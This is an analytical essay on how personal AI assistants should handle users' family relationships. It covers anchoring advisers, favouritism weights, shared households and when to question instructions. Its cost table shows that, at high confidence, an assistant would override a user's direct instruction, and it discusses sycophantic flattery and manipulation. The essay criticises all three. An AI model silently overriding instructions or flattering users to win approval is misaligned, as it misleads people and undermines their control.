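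A developer could ask for the rating a month later. In *Design Sketches* (2026), the research group Forethought suggests something similar for programs that recommend what people read and watch, which would learn from users' long-term endorsement instead of their short-term engagement. A later rating would help if the quarrel had ended badly and Ana regretted it. But the flattery may have convinced her that Eva was to blame, and she might then report that the advice was excellent and that she is better off without her sister. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' worry about systems that shape what their users want applies here too, because the advice has changed the person who is rating it.

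### Which self to serve

Personal advisers therefore need some way to decide whether Ana's preferences during a quarrel or her preferences a month later better represent her. Benjamin Lang, an Oxford philosopher (not Benjamin Lange, who wrote the survey of partiality), calls this the Anchoring Problem. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025), he imagines an adviser that keeps one model of its user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, and gives the advice it predicts will bring her closer to being that person. If her account of that person changes, the adviser can either "chase the horizon" by following her new account or "drop anchor" by holding her to the values she started with.

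Suppose Ana has told her adviser that she wants to be a better sister. After the quarrel, it suggests that she ring Eva, and she replies that being a good sister doesn't matter to her. Lang offers three explanations for such a denial:

1. The adviser's model was wrong, and she never had the aim.
2. She had it, but her values have changed.
3. She still has it, but is denying it because she can't face the phone call.

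If Ana is honest and knows herself well, the adviser can tell the first two apart by whether she says "I never wanted that" or "I no longer want that". Someone whose will has failed may say either. Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes such people as torn between two ways of valuing things, one that they endorse on reflection and one that moves them to act. He thinks the adviser should normally support the one that Ana endorses on reflection, but not always, because the other may be the beginning of a better view. In Mark Twain's novel, for example, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim, but helps him escape instead.

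Lang proposes that the adviser and user work through such cases together, which he calls "co-reasoning". The adviser asks what Ana was feeling when it made the suggestion, and whether she has overcome similar reluctance before. The more sudden and unexplained the change, the more explanation it asks for. If the answer remains unclear, it leaves its models of her unchanged and waits for more evidence, though it can't veto her decision.

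Lang expects this to protect relationships. A man who wants to be a more loving husband and father is unlikely to spend less time with his family after such conversations. That seems right for this man, but it protects his family only because he wants to be good to them. Lang accepts that someone who admired complete self-reliance might become more isolated.

Matthieu Queloz, another philosopher, had argued against personalised advisers in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025). Lang quotes his objection that such a system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". A prediction based on Ana's past can't settle whether she should forgive Eva, because that is up to her. Lang agrees that nobody can delegate such a decision, but thinks the objection fails against an adviser that only helps her to think.

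In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz replied that the partnership is unequal. An adviser with a perfect memory could tell Ana that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's view is an outlier. She would find this hard to resist even if the adviser was wrong. He also worried that companies or governments could use such advisers to manipulate people, and that the advisers would treat political problems as personal ones. A woman worn out by looking after her father might get advice on managing her time when the problem is a lack of public care.

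Lang answered in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025). He argues that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that it would be just as hard to resist if it came from 30 of Ana's friends and relatives or from her own diary. Outsiders could not steer an adviser that took in information only from its user, he says, though he accepts that it is difficult to check whether companies have built it that way. He adds that if a user cared about politics, her adviser would help her to think politically.

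The comparison with friends is less reassuring than it looks, because thirty friends would disagree about what the evidence meant and some would have noticed things that Ana never mentioned. The adviser has one record and one interpretation of it. A woman about to leave a violent husband may have said on 132 occasions that she loved him and wanted the marriage to work, and an adviser that treated her decision to leave as an outlier would be anchoring her to the marriage. Her earlier statements were sincere, so more of them would not strengthen the adviser's case. Lang's adviser would ask for her reasons, and she would have good ones, but it would ask when she most needed someone to believe her.

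### Building favouritism into an assistant

The systems described so far have no ties of their own. In *Love for Believable AI* (October 2026), Sebastian Cochinescu of the University of Bucharest describes a chatbot that itself favours some of its users. He starts from the hypothesis that people don't feel they matter to someone who treats everybody identically. He doesn't claim that the chatbot feels anything.

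He divides partiality into two parts. "Caring" is giving a user a larger share of something scarce, such as the number of times the chatbot starts a conversation, the amount of past conversation it looks up, or the length of its replies. "Particularity" is an estimate of this user's mood and needs, built up from their history together. The chatbot's weight for each user is

g = τ × (1 − e^(−d/12))

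where d is the number of messages the user has sent and τ is a score from 0 to 1 that Cochinescu calls trust. The score rises by at most 0.04 with each message, and rises faster if the message is long or refers to something they have talked about before.

Every user is guaranteed at least the service that the unmodified model would give a stranger. The chatbot then divides a fixed surplus among users in proportion to their weights. In Cochinescu's example, one user has sent 40 messages and has a trust of 0.8, so her weight is 0.77. A newcomer with 4 messages and a trust of 0.1 has a weight of 0.03, and a third user has a weight of 0.25. If the chatbot can start eight extra conversations, it starts six with the regular user, two with the third and none with the newcomer. The fixed surplus also limits favouritism, because no user can receive more than all of it, however long the relationship.

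This is a much better arrangement for strangers than a weight such as the λ in the compromise objective, which could lead a robot to take things from them. The minimum is separate from the competition, so the regular user's gains never reduce it. But the surplus goes to whoever talks most. Someone who sends long messages full of shared references can reach full trust in 25 messages, while someone who writes six words at a time and never mentions the past would need about 180. Cochinescu notes that close friends often write more briefly, so the formula might score them as distant. He would also not let payment or a company's wish to retain customers affect the shares, and would require the chatbot to reduce its attention to users who became dependent on it.

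To measure favouritism, he gave the chatbot the same questions as if from a known user and as if from a stranger, and averaged the differences in how often it started conversations, how often it mentioned shared history, how long its replies were and how closely they matched the user's tastes. A result of 0 means no favouritism. The users were simulated, with moods and needs that followed a script, and the chatbot ran on a very small model. In the largest test, with 16 simulated users, the result reached 0.23 after 48 messages, while his formula predicted 0.41.

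About nine-tenths of that difference remained when Cochinescu gave the chatbot somebody else's history, so most of it came from having a history at all, regardless of whose it was. The chatbot did estimate users' moods and needs better with the right history, with an accuracy of 0.62 compared with 0.25.

Favouritism could also make the service worse for the favourite. The original version put so much shared history into its replies that they became less relevant to the question. Quality fell by 0.084, more than the 0.05 change in either direction that Cochinescu had set as his limit. After he reduced the amount of history, quality stayed within the limit on the questions he had used for tuning, but not on a new set, where the longer replies raised the score by 0.083.

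The test of the minimum standard was weaker than it sounds. Strangers got exactly the same quality as from the unmodified model, but the test couldn't have shown a difference because both versions received identical instructions and the same random numbers. In a real service, many users would compete for the same computers at once, which could create one. One of the four measures, the number of conversations started, was just the number set by the formula, because the chatbot never wrote the messages. No real people took part, so the tests can't show whether anyone would feel favoured, or whether being favoured would be good for them. Cochinescu, who works on a commercial companion app, describes the result as a candidate for a later study with people.

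### Several people in one household

Family members who share one assistant would notice who got more of its time, whereas Cochinescu's users never meet. Suppose Ana, Ben and Ben's grandmother share an assistant with 10 free hours a week. It guarantees each of them 2 hours and divides the other 4 by Cochinescu's weights. If Ana is the regular user, the grandmother the occasional one and Ben the newcomer, Ana gets about 4.9 hours, the grandmother 3 and Ben 2.1. Ben may need the most help, because he is a child and is ill. A guaranteed minimum is a good idea for a household too, but the family would probably want to divide the remaining hours by need or choose the division themselves.

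Ties also give the members of a household different claims on each other. A mother may look at her young son's school messages, but not at her sister's letters. An assistant that treated "the user" as one role would miss this difference, and the four functions suggest a better approach. Parents have some authority over children, so Ana's instructions about Ben's bedtime can override his. Ana and Eva have no such authority over each other, and the assistant shouldn't create it by obeying whichever sister set up the account.

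Flattery would be worse in a shared home than in a private chat. If the sisters lived together and each complained to the same assistant about the other, an assistant trained to win their approval would tell both that they were right. If the live experiment is a guide, both would become surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, yet the developer would record them as satisfied. An assistant that had heard both sides could do more good than most outsiders, but only if the sisters had agreed on what it could repeat. Otherwise it might tell Eva something Ana had said in confidence.

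### Requests that would hurt a relative

More often, only one person in a quarrel has an assistant. Suppose Ana asks hers to write to Eva to say that Eva is no longer welcome at Ben's birthday party, and then to guess the password to Eva's email. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, point out that good friends hold each other to account for how they treat other people, and think that assistants should do the same for their users. They say an assistant can distance itself by becoming less warm or less forthcoming, disengage by refusing a request, or discourage the user by giving her a reason to reconsider.

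They recommend that the assistant normally begin with the mildest response and respond more strongly when the wrong is clearer and more serious. It should immediately refuse to break into Eva's email, as most developers' rules already require. The message about the party is unkind, but Ana is entitled to send it. The assistant might draft it, mention that Ben may ask where his aunt is, and suggest that Ana reread it in the morning. If she still wants to send it, the assistant should let her.

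Distancing seems the least suitable of the three for family quarrels. If an assistant turns cold towards a user who is angry with her sister, it loses the chance to mention her sister's side, which nobody else in the conversation can do. Lange and colleagues themselves warn that sudden changes of manner may upset people. They also leave open which standards of behaviour the assistant should uphold, since these vary between cultures. Some families would be scandalised if a sister were turned away from a child's party, while others would welcome it.

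The assistant has heard only Ana's account, and Eva may have done something that Ana is ashamed to describe. This limits how far it should go in discouraging Ana. Asking her how the evening looked to Eva is safer than defending Eva, because the assistant can ask without taking a view on who was right. The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did pass judgement, and they didn't test whether a question would work as well. A natural next experiment would test this and include a comparison group that got no advice.

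### When to ask

Suppose that during the quarrel Ana tells her assistant to stop reminding her of Eva's birthday. The assistant assigns probability p to the possibility that she is only angry and will regret this. If it stops and she didn't mean it, she misses the birthday, a loss of 10 points. If it keeps reminding her and she did mean it, she is irritated, a loss of 4. It could also ask whether she is sure, a loss of 1.

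| What the assistant does | Expected cost | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the reminders | 10 × p | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Goes on reminding her | 4 × (1 − p) | 3.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Asks her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.75. Below that range, the assistant should do as Ana says. Above it, by this calculation, it is best to ignore her direct instruction because the assistant is confident that it knows her better than she knows herself. Few people would accept this from a secretary, and after reading Queloz they might be even less willing to accept it from a machine with a perfect memory. A rule that lets the assistant question an instruction about Ana's own relationships, but not silently disregard it, would prevent this.

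The calculation also assumes that she answers truthfully. In the middle of a quarrel she would probably say that she was sure, whatever she really wanted, and the assistant would lose a point and learn nothing. If the birthday is three weeks away, the assistant can wait until the weekend to ask. If the birthday is tomorrow, it could offer to order a card anyway, which she could throw away.

An assistant that asked too many questions would be unbearable, for example if it asked Ana to confirm that she loves Ben before each dentist's appointment. It can safely infer that Ben prefers pasta, because a wrong guess spoils one dinner. It should be more careful about inferring whether Eva still counts as family, because a wrong guess could be hard to undo, and Ana's behaviour during one bad week is poor evidence.
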